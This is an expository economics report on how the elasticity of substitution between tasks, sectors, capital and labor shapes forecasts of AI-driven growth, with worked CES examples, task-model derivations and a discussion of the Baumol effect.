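# Task and sector complementarity versus capital–labor substitution in forecasts of AI-driven growth

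## What an elasticity of substitution is and why growth forecasts depend on it

The forecasts of AI-driven economic growth collected in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) range from an extra 0.1 percent a year over the next decade to an extra 30 percent. Part of the gap comes from different guesses about what AI systems will be able to do and how fast businesses will adopt them. Part of it may come from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. Forecasters often choose its value in a line or two. If cheap computing can make up for a shortage of nurses, builders and laboratory technicians, it can speed up growth across the whole economy. Otherwise, the economy eventually grows at roughly the pace of the work that computing does not affect.

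Two recent models show how much a growth forecast can depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, describes a model in which automating 13 percent of tasks is enough for what it calls explosive growth. It concedes that the model sets the elasticity at exactly one, and that this rules out any bottleneck from work only people can do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), sets the same elasticity well below one and gets an acceleration that takes decades to build.

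Still, differences in elasticity cannot explain all the disagreement among growth forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) keeps the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 in every scenario. Its scenarios nevertheless range from less than half a point of extra growth by 2030 to growth of 15 percent a year, mostly because AI takes over very different amounts of work in each. The paper does not assign them probabilities. The AI Frontiers commentary leaves elasticities out of its explanation and attributes the disagreement to which tasks AI can do, how much friction slows its adoption, and whether it can automate invention.

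### Production functions, complements and substitutes

A production function is a formula that gives total output from given quantities of inputs. The simplest growth models have two inputs, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labor, and most of them assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs doubles output. The shape of the function determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, which the British economist John Hicks introduced in 1932, measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms use 0.5 percent more machines per worker when the elasticity is 0.5, and 2 percent more when it is 2.

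Inputs are complements if their elasticity of substitution is below one and substitutes if it is above one. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of growth models, gives bicycle frames and wheels as an example of perfect complements, which have an elasticity of zero. However cheap wheels become, a bicycle maker still wants two for each frame. Its example of substitutes is factory-made and handmade goods. When the Industrial Revolution made factory goods cheaper and more plentiful, people bought so many more of them that they took a larger share of household spending.

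Economists often call these two cases "gross complements" and "gross substitutes." The word "gross" matters because almost any two inputs are complements in a looser sense. More machines usually make each worker more productive, for example, and this can be true even when the elasticity is 2 or 5.

### Multiplying one input by a thousand

Most growth models use a production function whose elasticity stays the same whatever the quantities of the inputs. Economists call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. With two inputs X and Z that carry equal weight, it reads

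Y = (½·X^ρ + ½·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula is a kind of average. At σ = 0.5 the exponent ρ equals −1, and output is the reciprocal of the average of the two reciprocals. At σ = 2 the exponent is ½, so one averages the square roots and squares the result. At σ = 1 the exponent is zero and the formula breaks down, but as σ approaches one it turns into the square root of X times Z, the equal-weight case of what economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

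One unit each of X and Z produces one unit of output at any elasticity. If X rises to 1,000 and Z stays at 1, output depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, the reciprocals of the inputs average 0.5005, and output is the reciprocal of that average, 1.998. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of 1,000, or 31.6. At an elasticity of 2, the square roots of the inputs average 16.3, and output is the square of that average, 266.

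| Elasticity | Output when X = 1,000 | Output when X = 1,000,000 | Limit as X grows forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.998 | 1.999998 | 2 |
| 1 | 31.6 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

With the lowest elasticity, the first thousandfold increase in X doubles output and the second adds almost nothing, because once the reciprocal of X is close to zero, output depends almost entirely on the single unit of Z. With Z fixed, output has such a ceiling if and only if the elasticity is below one.

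The height of the ceiling varies a great deal, though. At an elasticity of 0.9, output can rise at most 512-fold, and a thousandfold increase in X raises it only about 17-fold, roughly half the 31.6-fold rise at an elasticity of one. Whether the elasticity is above or below one therefore determines what happens in the very long run, but over a decade or two its exact size can matter more. The ceiling also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is twice the starting output if Z has a weight of 50 percent, and ten times if Z has a weight of 10 percent.

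### Abundance and the share of spending

The elasticity also determines how buyers divide their money as one input becomes plentiful. In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, meaning the extra output that one more unit brings. For the CES function with equal weights, this makes the price of X relative to the price of Z equal to (X/Z)^(−1/σ). Multiplying by the relative quantity X/Z gives relative spending:

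spending on X ÷ spending on Z = (X/Z)^((σ − 1)/σ)

When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so the input that becomes abundant loses share. Its price falls proportionally more than its quantity rises. When σ is above one, the abundant input gains share, and when σ equals one, shares stay constant. In the worked example, X begins with half of all spending. After the thousandfold increase, its share is 0.1 percent if σ is 0.5, 50 percent if σ is 1, and 97 percent if σ is 2.

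This cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to one input. Because each input earns its marginal product, the share also gives the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by one percent. Output growth is then the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares. In the first case, where X receives 0.1 percent of spending, output would rise by about 0.05 percent if X grew by 50 percent in a year. Output growth falls toward the growth rate of the slow input, and when the inputs are whole industries, economists call this slowdown the Baumol effect.

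Computers provide a rough real-world check on the rule. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. The rule predicts such a fall for an input with an elasticity below one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the share also depends on how much work firms give to computers. The share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, which the rule can't explain because it holds everything except the quantities fixed.

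An input's income can rise even as its share of spending falls. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the scarce input Z receives only 3 percent of spending, but each unit earns 16 times as much as at the start because total output is 266 times larger. With an elasticity of 0.5, Z receives 99.9 percent of spending, but each unit earns only four times as much as at the start. If Z is labor, wages could therefore be lower when workers receive nearly all income than when they receive almost none.

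### Three elasticities in one growth model

An elasticity of substitution can enter a model of AI and growth in three places, and a value that is right for one may be badly wrong for another.

The capital–labor elasticity measures how much the ratio of machines to workers in a firm, an industry or a whole economy changes when wages change relative to the cost of machines. It covers every kind of adjustment, including using machines for jobs that people used to do.

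The task elasticity measures how easily the output of one task can replace the output of another in making a product. In an example from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A billion more inversions do little for a research project that lacks a good question. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links". When the elasticity is below one, every task is essential, and output stays finite if even one task is in finite supply, no matter how much there is of the others.

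The sector elasticity likewise measures how easily the output of one industry can replace that of another, either as goods for consumers or as inputs for other industries. The mathematics carries over because, as Trammell and Korinek observe, a consumer resembles a factory that turns goods into satisfaction. Their example of a good with poor substitutes is food, which took a much larger share of people's incomes when it was scarce.

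The elasticity of substitution between people and machines within a task, the elasticity between tasks, and the elasticity between capital and labor in the whole economy are separate numbers. In a model by Korinek and colleagues, a lawyer and a machine are perfect substitutes for any single contract review, so the client uses the cheaper one. The elasticity between one review and another, or between reviewing contracts and taking a patient's history, is 0.5. The economy-wide elasticity between capital and labor is neither infinite nor 0.5, because it also depends on how many tasks switch from people to machines when prices change. Jones and Tonetti show that this switching pushes the capital–labor elasticity above the task elasticity. Even so, several well-known models of AI-driven growth take their task elasticity from estimates of substitution between capital and labor, as *Efficiency vs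 Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes.

### Explosive growth and labor that can accumulate

In most of this debate, explosive growth means growth in world output of about 30 percent a year or more. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as world output in a given year exceeding 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years, whereas at 3 percent it takes more than twenty-three. Trammell and Korinek use "growth explosion" in stricter senses, for a growth rate that rises without limit or for output that reaches infinity in finite time. They add that physics rules out infinite output, so the relevant question is whether growth could follow such a path until land or energy runs short.

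Growth is slow today partly because only one of the two main inputs can accumulate. A society can use its savings to build more machines, but not to get more workers. With a capital–labor elasticity below one, adding machines alone can raise output only up to a ceiling, like the one in the table. With an elasticity of exactly one there is no ceiling, but growth still fades, because a thousand times as many machines produce only about 30 times as much output, so savings shrink relative to the stock of machines. Growth in output per person, roughly 2 percent a year in the developed world, has therefore depended on technology that makes each worker more effective.

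AI that could do workers' jobs would change this, because people could build more of it. In the extreme case, capital is a perfect substitute for labor and output is A·K + B·L, where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later edition of the survey, describes A as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. If A is 1 and people put 30 percent of output into new machines, then, ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines and output both soon grow by about 30 percent a year. Each added machine raises output by the same amount, because it is also a new worker. If A keeps rising, growth speeds up.

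Capital accumulation can sustain growth even when capital and labor are not perfect substitutes. In the equal-weight example with an elasticity of 2, output settles near a quarter of the capital stock when capital is the abundant input. Saving 30 percent of output would then sustain growth of about 7.5 percent a year, which is several times the historical rate but well short of explosive.

The speed of this process depends on what an artificial worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, from the price of computing hardware and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs, that a system able to do an average worker's job might cost about $15,000. At that price, growth in their model exceeds 30 percent a year once people save a fifth of output, in line with past saving rates in Western countries, even without technological progress. The result depends heavily on the assumption that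 the software can match the brain's efficiency and do everything an average American worker does.

Research adds a second loop, and Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* sets out the historical case for it. Until about 1880, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again, so growth accelerated over the centuries. The loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI systems that do research could close the loop again, with extra output paying for more AI systems instead of more children. The loop can accelerate growth because everyone can use the same idea at once. Doubling the workers and machines would roughly double output even without new ideas, and any ideas the additional workers had would raise it further. Some economists dispute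 this reading of history because they think institutions mattered more than population, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this is a reason for less confidence.

Both loops need AI to be a substitute for labor in general. If AI can do only some of a worker's tasks, output still requires people to do the others, and if the task elasticity is below one, those remaining tasks set a new ceiling.

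## How capital–labor substitution arises from separate tasks

When wages rise, a firm can use less labor in two ways. It can rely more on the tasks that machines already do and less on those that people do, or it can give machines tasks that people used to do. The capital–labor elasticity covers both responses, while the task elasticity covers only the first. Task models separate these responses by treating production as a set of tasks, each assigned to whichever factor does it more cheaply.

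### The task model

Joseph Zeira wrote down the basic model in 1998. Output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of many intermediate goods, or tasks, so the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly one. People can do any of the tasks, and machines can do those that engineers have learned to automate. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain why the model doesn't fit the historical record. In the model, capital's share of income equals the weight of the automated tasks, and the long-run growth rate rises with that share. Two centuries of automation should therefore have pushed both steadily upward, but in the United States both were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century.

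Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed one repair. Their model allows an elasticity other than one, and research in it can either automate an old task or invent a new one for people to do, so the automated fraction can stay constant. Aghion and his coauthors chose another: they kept the list of tasks fixed and set the elasticity between tasks below one. Jones and Tonetti follow that second route but let machines and people differ in how good they are at each task. Their model, slightly simplified, is

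Y = (∫ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i = ψ_ki·K_i + ψ_ℓi·L_i

The first line is the CES function again, with a continuum of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, in place of two inputs, and σ is the task elasticity. In the second line, K_i and L_i are the machines and workers assigned to task i, and ψ_ki and ψ_ℓi are what one machine and one worker produce at it. The full model also has a weight for each task and a general productivity term. Folding the weights into the ψ's and leaving out the general term doesn't affect anything that follows.

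Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task because the second line is a simple sum. The model by Korinek and colleagues treats contract reviews this way. If a machine reviews ten contracts an hour and a lawyer reviews two, one machine replaces five lawyers on that task, however many of either the firm already has. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) notes in its appendix that the σ in the first line is therefore not the elasticity between capital and labor in the second, which is infinite.

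Perfect substitution within a task is a simplification. A carpenter driving nails needs a hammer, and most machines need somebody to watch them. In *Tasks at work*, a survey of these models, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) argue that the models' conclusions still hold when workers need some tools and machines need some operators, as long as the tools and operators account for a small part of the cost.

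Given a wage w and a rental price of capital r, the firm compares costs. A machine that rents for $100 an hour and reviews ten contracts costs $10 a contract, and a lawyer who earns $60 and reviews two costs $30. In general the firm uses machines for task i whenever

ψ_ki/ψ_ℓi ≥ r/w

The tasks that pass this test make up the automated set, and β is the fraction of all tasks that are automated. The right-hand side contains the wage, so the automated set depends on prices as well as on engineering. A machine that is too clumsy to be worth renting when workers earn $20 an hour may be worth it when they earn $60.

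### Holding the automated set fixed

Suppose first that no task can change hands. A firm that minimizes its costs buys less of a task when it becomes more expensive, with elasticity σ. If the final product has a price of 1, this gives the amount of each factor that goes to each task:

K_i = Y·ψ_ki^(σ−1)·r^(−σ) for tasks in the automated set

L_i = Y·ψ_ℓi^(σ−1)·w^(−σ) for the rest

Adding up over tasks and dividing one total by the other gives

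K/L = (Γ_k/Γ_ℓ)·(w/r)^σ

where Γ_k is the sum of ψ_ki^(σ−1) over the tasks machines do and Γ_ℓ is the sum of ψ_ℓi^(σ−1) over the tasks people do. Acemoglu and colleagues call these sums task shares. With a fixed automated set they are constants, so when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, the ratio of machines to workers rises by σ percent. The capital–labor elasticity then equals the task elasticity.

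Jones and Tonetti state the same result as a production function. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ as before,

Y = ((B·K)^ρ + (A·L)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where B = Γ_k^(1/(σ−1)) and A = Γ_ℓ^(1/(σ−1)). *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) arrives at the same form for an economy with many occupations, again on the condition that the assignment of tasks is given. The formula looks exactly like the textbook function with two inputs, in which B measures how good machines are and A how good workers are. But A and B also depend on which tasks are in the automated set, and automation moves them in directions that the textbook reading would not suggest.

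For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and machines can do a fraction β of the tasks exactly as well as people but cannot do the others at all. Then B = 1/β² and A = 1/(1−β)². The table gives output for one unit of labor.

| Fraction of tasks automated | Output with 1,000 machines | Output with 2,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 75 percent | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 90 percent | 92.5 | 96.1 |

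With half of the tasks automated, doubling the number of machines raises output by about 0.05 percent. Automating half of the remaining human tasks, with no new machines, roughly quadruples output. The same labor now covers a quarter of the tasks instead of half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much labor. Machines are so plentiful that spreading them over more tasks hardly reduces output.

In the formula, this raises A from 4 to 16 and lowers B from 4 to 1.8. Aghion and colleagues call automation of this kind labor-augmenting and capital-depleting, and the result holds only when σ is below one. When Jones and Tonetti fit the two-input function to data on the American private business sector since 1950, A grows by 2.3 percent a year and B shrinks by 1 percent a year. They think this kind of automation explains the odd result. B shrinks because firms have been spreading machines over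 more tasks, not because the machines have been getting worse.

### Letting tasks change hands

Now let firms reassign tasks when prices change. Taking logarithms of the expression for K/L gives

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + ln(Γ_k/Γ_ℓ)

and the capital–labor elasticity is the rate at which the left side changes with ln(w/r):

capital–labor elasticity = σ + d ln(Γ_k/Γ_ℓ)/d ln(w/r)

When wages rise relative to the cost of capital, some tasks become automated and no automated tasks return to labor, so Γ_k rises, Γ_ℓ falls, and the extra term is positive. The term is zero only if no task is close enough to the automation threshold to switch. Acemoglu and colleagues derive a version for many groups of workers and call the two parts substitution between tasks and substitution within marginal tasks.

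The size of the extra term depends on how many tasks are near the dividing line. Suppose that machines do half of all tasks, that σ is 0.3, and that tasks near the line use about as much of their factor as the average task does. Suppose also that when tasks are ordered by the machines' relative advantage, that advantage falls by 10 percent over each hundredth of the list near the line. A 1 percent rise in the relative wage then shifts the line by a tenth of a hundredth, so one task in a thousand moves from workers to machines. The automated half grows by 0.2 percent and the human half shrinks by 0.2 percent. This raises the ratio of machines to workers by 0.4 percent, and σ adds another 0.3 percent, so the capital–labor elasticity is 0.7.

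If the relative advantage falls twice as steeply, half as many tasks switch and the aggregate elasticity is 0.5. If it falls half as steeply, the aggregate elasticity is 1.1, and an economist who looked only at total capital and total labor would class them as substitutes, even though the task elasticity is 0.3 in all three cases.

Acemoglu and colleagues also study an economy in which each task is always done by the same factor, because machines can't do the human tasks and nobody would pay people to do the machines' tasks. The capital–labor elasticity in that economy is σ even after firms have fully adjusted. This seems to describe some work today. If engineers don't know how to build a machine that can calm a frightened patient, no plausible rise in nurses' wages would lead hospitals to use one.

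The extra term counts only the tasks that switch because prices changed. If a new AI system can do a task that no machine could do before, the task can be automated without any change in wages, and no value of the capital–labor elasticity captures this. Forecasters who use the textbook function have to represent such a system as better machines, meaning a higher B. Acemoglu and colleagues object that this builds in an optimistic conclusion, because in the standard framework a higher B always raises the real wages of every group of workers. When machines take over a group's tasks, that group's wages can fall if the loss of those tasks outweighs the gain from higher output.

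### An upper limit on the task elasticity

Since the extra term can't be negative, a measured capital–labor elasticity is an upper limit on σ. Jones and Tonetti use this argument to defend their choice of σ = 0.3, which is at or below most published estimates of the capital–labor elasticity.

The argument is sound but one-sided. A measured elasticity of 0.7 is consistent with a task elasticity of 0.7 and no switching, and equally consistent with a task elasticity of 0.1 and a great deal of switching. Which one is true makes a large difference to forecasts. If automated and human tasks have equal weights and human work is fixed, unlimited machine output multiplies total output by at most 5.0 when the task elasticity is 0.7, by 1.35 when it is 0.3, and by 1.08 when it is 0.1.

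Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an elasticity estimated where firms cannot reassign tasks is σ itself, rather than an upper limit on it. A study of factories that face a sudden wage rise, before they have had time to re-equip, should therefore come closer to the task elasticity than a study of how whole industries adapt over decades. Both kinds of study may still miss the number that a forecast of AI needs. An estimate from car plants puts an upper limit on the elasticity between the tasks of making cars, but it gives little information about the tasks in a hospital or a research laboratory. An estimate that is biased downward could also fall below the true σ, in which case it would not be an upper limit.

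### Near-perfect complements that look like substitutes

The gap between the elasticity of substitution between tasks and the elasticity between capital and labor can be arbitrarily large. The clearest demonstration adapts a method from trade economics that Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum used in 2002 to describe how productivity differs between countries. Acemoglu and colleagues apply it to groups of workers in an economy without capital. Replacing one of the groups with machines gives a result about capital and labor.

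Suppose that in each task, the productivity of machines and the productivity of people are independent random draws from the same Fréchet distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−x^(−θ)). When the shape parameter θ is large, most draws are close together. When it is small, machines are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

The derivation has three steps. The first is to find the fraction of tasks that machines do more cheaply, which for this distribution is

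β = w^θ/(w^θ + r^θ)

The second uses a special property of the Fréchet distribution. Among the tasks that machines win, the cost of a task has the same distribution as it has among the tasks that people win. The average automated task therefore costs as much as the average human task, and firms spend the same amount on each, whatever σ is. Total spending on machines relative to workers is then just the ratio of the numbers of tasks:

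rK/(wL) = β/(1−β) = (w/r)^θ

The last step is to multiply both sides by w/r, which gives

K/L = (w/r)^(1+θ)

The capital–labor elasticity is 1 + θ, which does not depend on σ. Substitution between tasks contributes σ and switching tasks between capital and labor contributes 1 + θ − σ, so σ cancels when the two are added. The result requires σ to be below 1 + θ. Otherwise buyers would concentrate their spending on the few tasks with extremely high draws, and output would be infinite.

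The table uses θ = 2, which gives a capital–labor elasticity of 3, and σ = 0.1, which makes the tasks close to perfect complements. It compares an economy that can reassign tasks with one that must keep its initial set of automated tasks. Labor is fixed, and output is relative to its starting level.

| Machines per worker | Wage relative to cost of capital | Tasks automated | Output, tasks free to switch | Output, automated set frozen |
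|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 percent | 3.95 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99 percent | 359 | 1.08 |

When the division of tasks between workers and machines is fixed, output can never rise by more than 8 percent. When firms can reassign tasks, a thousandfold increase in machines raises output 359-fold, and output has no upper limit. As machines become abundant, labor becomes relatively expensive, so firms shift more tasks to machines and workers concentrate on the few that remain.

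This works because a Fréchet draw is never zero. Machines can do every task at some cost, so a high enough wage makes it worthwhile to automate any of them. If 1 percent of the tasks were impossible for machines, output in the example could never exceed about 60 times its starting level. The capital–labor elasticity would also fall from about 3 toward 0.1 as fewer tasks were left to switch from labor to machines. Trammell and Korinek report a similar result from Jakub Growiec's work, in which tasks are complements and capital and labor remain complements under partial automation but become substitutes under full automation.

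The example shows that σ alone does not determine how well capital substitutes for labor. It describes the present economy poorly, because it can only produce capital–labor elasticities above one, and most estimates are below one. Other patterns of productivity give different elasticities. Acemoglu and colleagues describe one, due to Joachim Hubmer and Pascual Restrepo, in which the tasks are complements but output is exactly Cobb-Douglas in capital and labor, with a capital–labor elasticity of one. An economist who saw only the totals would find a constant capital share and no evidence that the tasks are complements.

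The capital–labor elasticity also depends on whether machines and people are good at the same tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues allow the productivity draws for machines and people to be correlated, and the elasticity becomes 1 + θ/(1−c), where c runs from zero for independent draws up toward one. With θ = 2 and c = 0.5 it is 5 instead of 3, because machines and people can do more of the tasks at similar cost. Jones and Tonetti suspect that the correlation is actually negative. They cite Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people, such as playing chess, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks easy for people, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for machines. If that is right, machines and people have similar costs in fewer tasks than independent draws would imply, and the elasticity should lie closer to σ.

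### Shifts of demand between plants

The analysis so far has covered only one product. An economy contains many plants, and some use far more machinery than others. When wages rise, the plants that rely most on labor have to raise their prices most, and they lose customers to plants that use more machinery. Capital then replaces labor in the economy as a whole, even if no plant changes its methods.

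Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, give a formula for the combined effect:

σ_agg = (1 − χ)·σ_p + χ·ε

Here σ_agg is the capital–labor elasticity for all plants together, σ_p is the elasticity within a plant, and ε is the elasticity of demand for a plant's product. The weight χ measures how much plants differ in their mix of capital and labor. It equals the variance of the plants' capital shares, weighted by each plant's spending on capital and labor, divided by α(1 − α), where α is the overall capital share. It is zero when all plants use the same mix and one when each plant uses only capital or only labor.

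Suppose two plants each spend $100 on capital and labor, with $20 going to capital in the first and $40 in the second. The overall capital share is 0.3 and each plant's share differs from it by 0.1, so χ is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.048. Let σ_p be 0.4 and ε be 4. If wages rise by 1 percent, costs rise by 0.8 percent in the first plant and 0.6 percent in the second. Because of this 0.2-point gap, customers buy 0.8 percent more from the second plant relative to the first. The formula gives an overall elasticity of 0.952 × 0.4 + 0.048 × 4, which is 0.38 + 0.19, or 0.57. A third of this comes from customers changing suppliers. Oberfield and Raval find about the same proportion in American manufacturing, where they estimate an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 within plants and 0.5 to 0.7 for the sector.

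The task model with a fixed set of automated tasks is a special case of the formula. If one treats each task as a small plant that uses only machines or only people, χ is one and the overall elasticity equals σ, the elasticity of demand between the plants.

Both kinds of mixing can affect a single estimate. If the task elasticity inside each of the two plants is 0.2 and switching adds another 0.2, σ_p is 0.4 and the overall figure is 0.57. With equal weights, a forecaster who took 0.57 for the task elasticity would conclude that unlimited machine output could multiply total output by 2.5. With the true value of 0.2, the maximum is 1.19.

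Materials weaken the effect of customers changing suppliers. If a plant spends most of its money on steel, a rise in wages barely raises its price, and it loses few customers. Oberfield and Raval therefore replace ε with a weighted average of ε and the elasticity between materials and the plant's own capital and labor. If the weights are equal and the elasticity for materials is 1, the overall capital–labor elasticity in the example falls from 0.57 to 0.50.

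Aggregation can change an elasticity of substitution, as Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955. In his model, plants that cannot substitute between inputs at all can together behave like a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of one. His result depends on a particular distribution of productivity across plants, just as the Fréchet result depends on one across tasks. Oberfield and Raval avoid assuming a distribution by measuring how capital shares differ across plants in the census of manufactures.

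Their formula also shows how the upper-limit argument could fail for a whole country. Demand between competing plants is elastic, so including it raises the overall elasticity above that of a single plant. The same formula applies with industries in place of plants, and ε then becomes the sector elasticity. Customers can switch from one furniture maker to another much more easily than from furniture to surgery. If the sector elasticity is lower than the elasticity inside the average industry, shifts of demand between industries lower the national elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.6 inside industries, a sector elasticity of 0.2 and a χ of 0.05, the national elasticity is 0.58. The effect is small here because χ is small, but it grows as industries diverge in how much of their work machines do. An estimate from individual plants therefore gives a safer upper limit on the task elasticity than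 a national estimate does.

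## Complementary sectors and the Baumol effect

The plant formula also applies to whole industries, with the sector elasticity replacing the elasticity of demand between plants. In the last example, a low sector elasticity barely changed the national capital–labor elasticity. A low sector elasticity can affect growth much more through the Baumol effect, in which an industry with faster productivity growth loses its share of spending, so its progress adds less to overall growth. The economist William Baumol set out this argument in 1967.

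### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour of work rises steadily and activities where it rises only occasionally. He traced the difference to whether labor is mainly a means of making the product or part of the product itself. Air conditioner buyers don't care how many hours of work went into the machine, so the manufacturer can cut them. Parents judge a school partly by how much time a teacher can give each child, and they worry when classes grow to 50 pupils. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and few listeners would want that reduced.

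In Baumol's model, labor is the only input, and both sectors pay the same wage because workers would otherwise leave the one that paid less. Suppose an hour of work in the fast sector produces 2 percent more each year, and wages rise by 2 percent to match. The fast sector's cost per unit stays the same. In the slow sector, an hour of work costs 2 percent more each year but produces no more, so the cost per unit rises by 2 percent a year without limit, however well the sector is managed.

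The effect on growth depends on the buyers. If the sector elasticity is one, they go on dividing their money in the same proportions, and the slow sector's output dwindles relative to the fast sector's. Baumol also considered buyers who insist on a fixed ratio of the two products, which means an elasticity of zero. Workers then have to move into the slow sector until it employs almost everyone, and the economy's growth rate is

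r/(1 + K·e^(rt))

where r is productivity growth in the fast sector, t is the number of years, and K is the number of workers in the slow sector for each worker in the fast sector at the start. With r at 10 percent and equal numbers at the start, growth is 5 percent at first, 1.2 percent after 20 years, and eventually zero.

### Ten percent a year against nothing

Most pairs of products fall between those used in a fixed ratio and those that easily replace each other. The table uses Baumol's assumptions, except that the elasticity of substitution between the sectors is 0.5 in one case and 2 in the other. Productivity grows by 10 percent a year, compounded continuously, in one sector and not at all in the other. Each sector starts with half of spending and half of the workers.

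| Year | Fast sector's share, elasticity 0.5 | Growth | Output | Fast sector's share, elasticity 2 | Growth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% | 1.0 | 50% | 5.0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 38% | 3.8% | 1.5 | 73% | 7.3% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 27% | 2.7% | 2.1 | 88% | 8.8% | 4.2 |
| 30 | 18% | 1.8% | 2.7 | 95% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 40 | 12% | 1.2% | 3.1 | 98% | 9.8% | 27.8 |
| 50 | 8% | 0.8% | 3.4 | 99% | 9.9% | 74.7 |

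The shares follow from the CES spending rule, under which relative spending equals the relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. After 50 years the fast sector is 148 times as productive as at the start, so its product costs 1/148 as much relative to the slow sector's. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy about 12 times as much of the fast product relative to the slow one, and their relative spending on it is about a twelfth as much. Growth in each row is the fast sector's share times 10 percent.

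At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed four times its starting level. In the thousandfold example at the start of the report, the ceiling was twice the starting level because the scarce input was fixed. Here, workers move to the slow sector as the fast one needs fewer of them, eventually doubling the slow sector's output.

At an elasticity of 2, buyers move away from the slow sector, and after 50 years it produces about 1 percent of its initial output. Baumol thought hand-worked furniture and the running of large private houses were already declining in this way.

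The sectors' shares depend only on the productivity gap between them. If the fast sector improved by 20 percent a year instead of 10, growth would start at 10 percent but slow sooner, because the economy would reach the shares in the last row after 25 years instead of 50.

The growth figures also depend on how statisticians weight the two products. The table uses current spending shares, which is close to American practice. Coey (2025), in an essay on Baumol's argument, points out that growth need not fade if one values output at fixed prices. With an elasticity of 0.5 and year-0 prices, output would grow by 5 percent a year forever and reach 12 times its starting level after 50 years. That figure values the fast product at what it cost when it was scarce, although people would by then pay very little for more of it. The 3.4 in the table is the better guide to how much better off buyers are.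 Coey's larger point, which holds on either measure, is that growth can fall close to zero in a society that has become several times richer, so a low growth rate alone doesn't show that AI has changed little.

### Machines in the slow sector

Baumol said that leaving out every input except labor only made his argument easier to present. Ngai and Pissarides (2004) disagree in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*. In their model, every sector combines capital and labor in a Cobb-Douglas function, and one sector, which they call manufacturing, makes the machines for all the others. Even a sector that never improves its methods can give its workers more machines as machines get cheaper.

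Their equations imply that consumption per person grows at

γ_m·α/(1 − α) + γ̄

where γ_m is productivity growth in manufacturing, α is capital's share of income, and γ̄ is the average of productivity growth across sectors, weighted by what consumers spend on each. Take α as one third and γ_m as 10 percent, and let the other sector stand still. The first term is then 5 percent. The second starts at 5 percent if consumers divide their spending equally, and with a sector elasticity below one it falls toward zero. Growth therefore drops from 10 percent to 5, and stays there. Ngai and Pissarides measure output in units of manufactured goods, and by that measure growth holds steady at 15 percent.

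The result depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption, which sets the capital–labor elasticity inside the slow sector at one. Under this assumption, each doubling of equipment per teacher raises teaching output by the same percentage. If the elasticity in teaching is below one, extra equipment eventually adds almost nothing, and growth falls toward zero as Baumol said. How far cheap machines can counter the Baumol effect therefore depends on the capital–labor elasticity in the industries where machines have so far contributed least.

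### Price effects and income effects

Spending also shifts because people get richer. A family whose income doubles doesn't eat twice as much, even if the price of food stays the same. This is an income effect, while the shift in the table is a price effect. Ngai and Pissarides leave out income effects by assuming that, at given prices, people who become richer buy more of everything in the same proportion. In their model, any shift between two consumer industries therefore comes from a gap in productivity growth. Each year, relative employment changes by (1 − σ) times the gap, and relative quantities change by σ times the gap.

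Other economists explain the same shifts by rising income. In their models, spending can move from farms to factories to services even if productivity grows at the same rate in all three. *Capital–labor substitution* (2017), an article in *Theoretical Economics*, lists many such studies and notes that Timo Boppart combined the two explanations in 2014.

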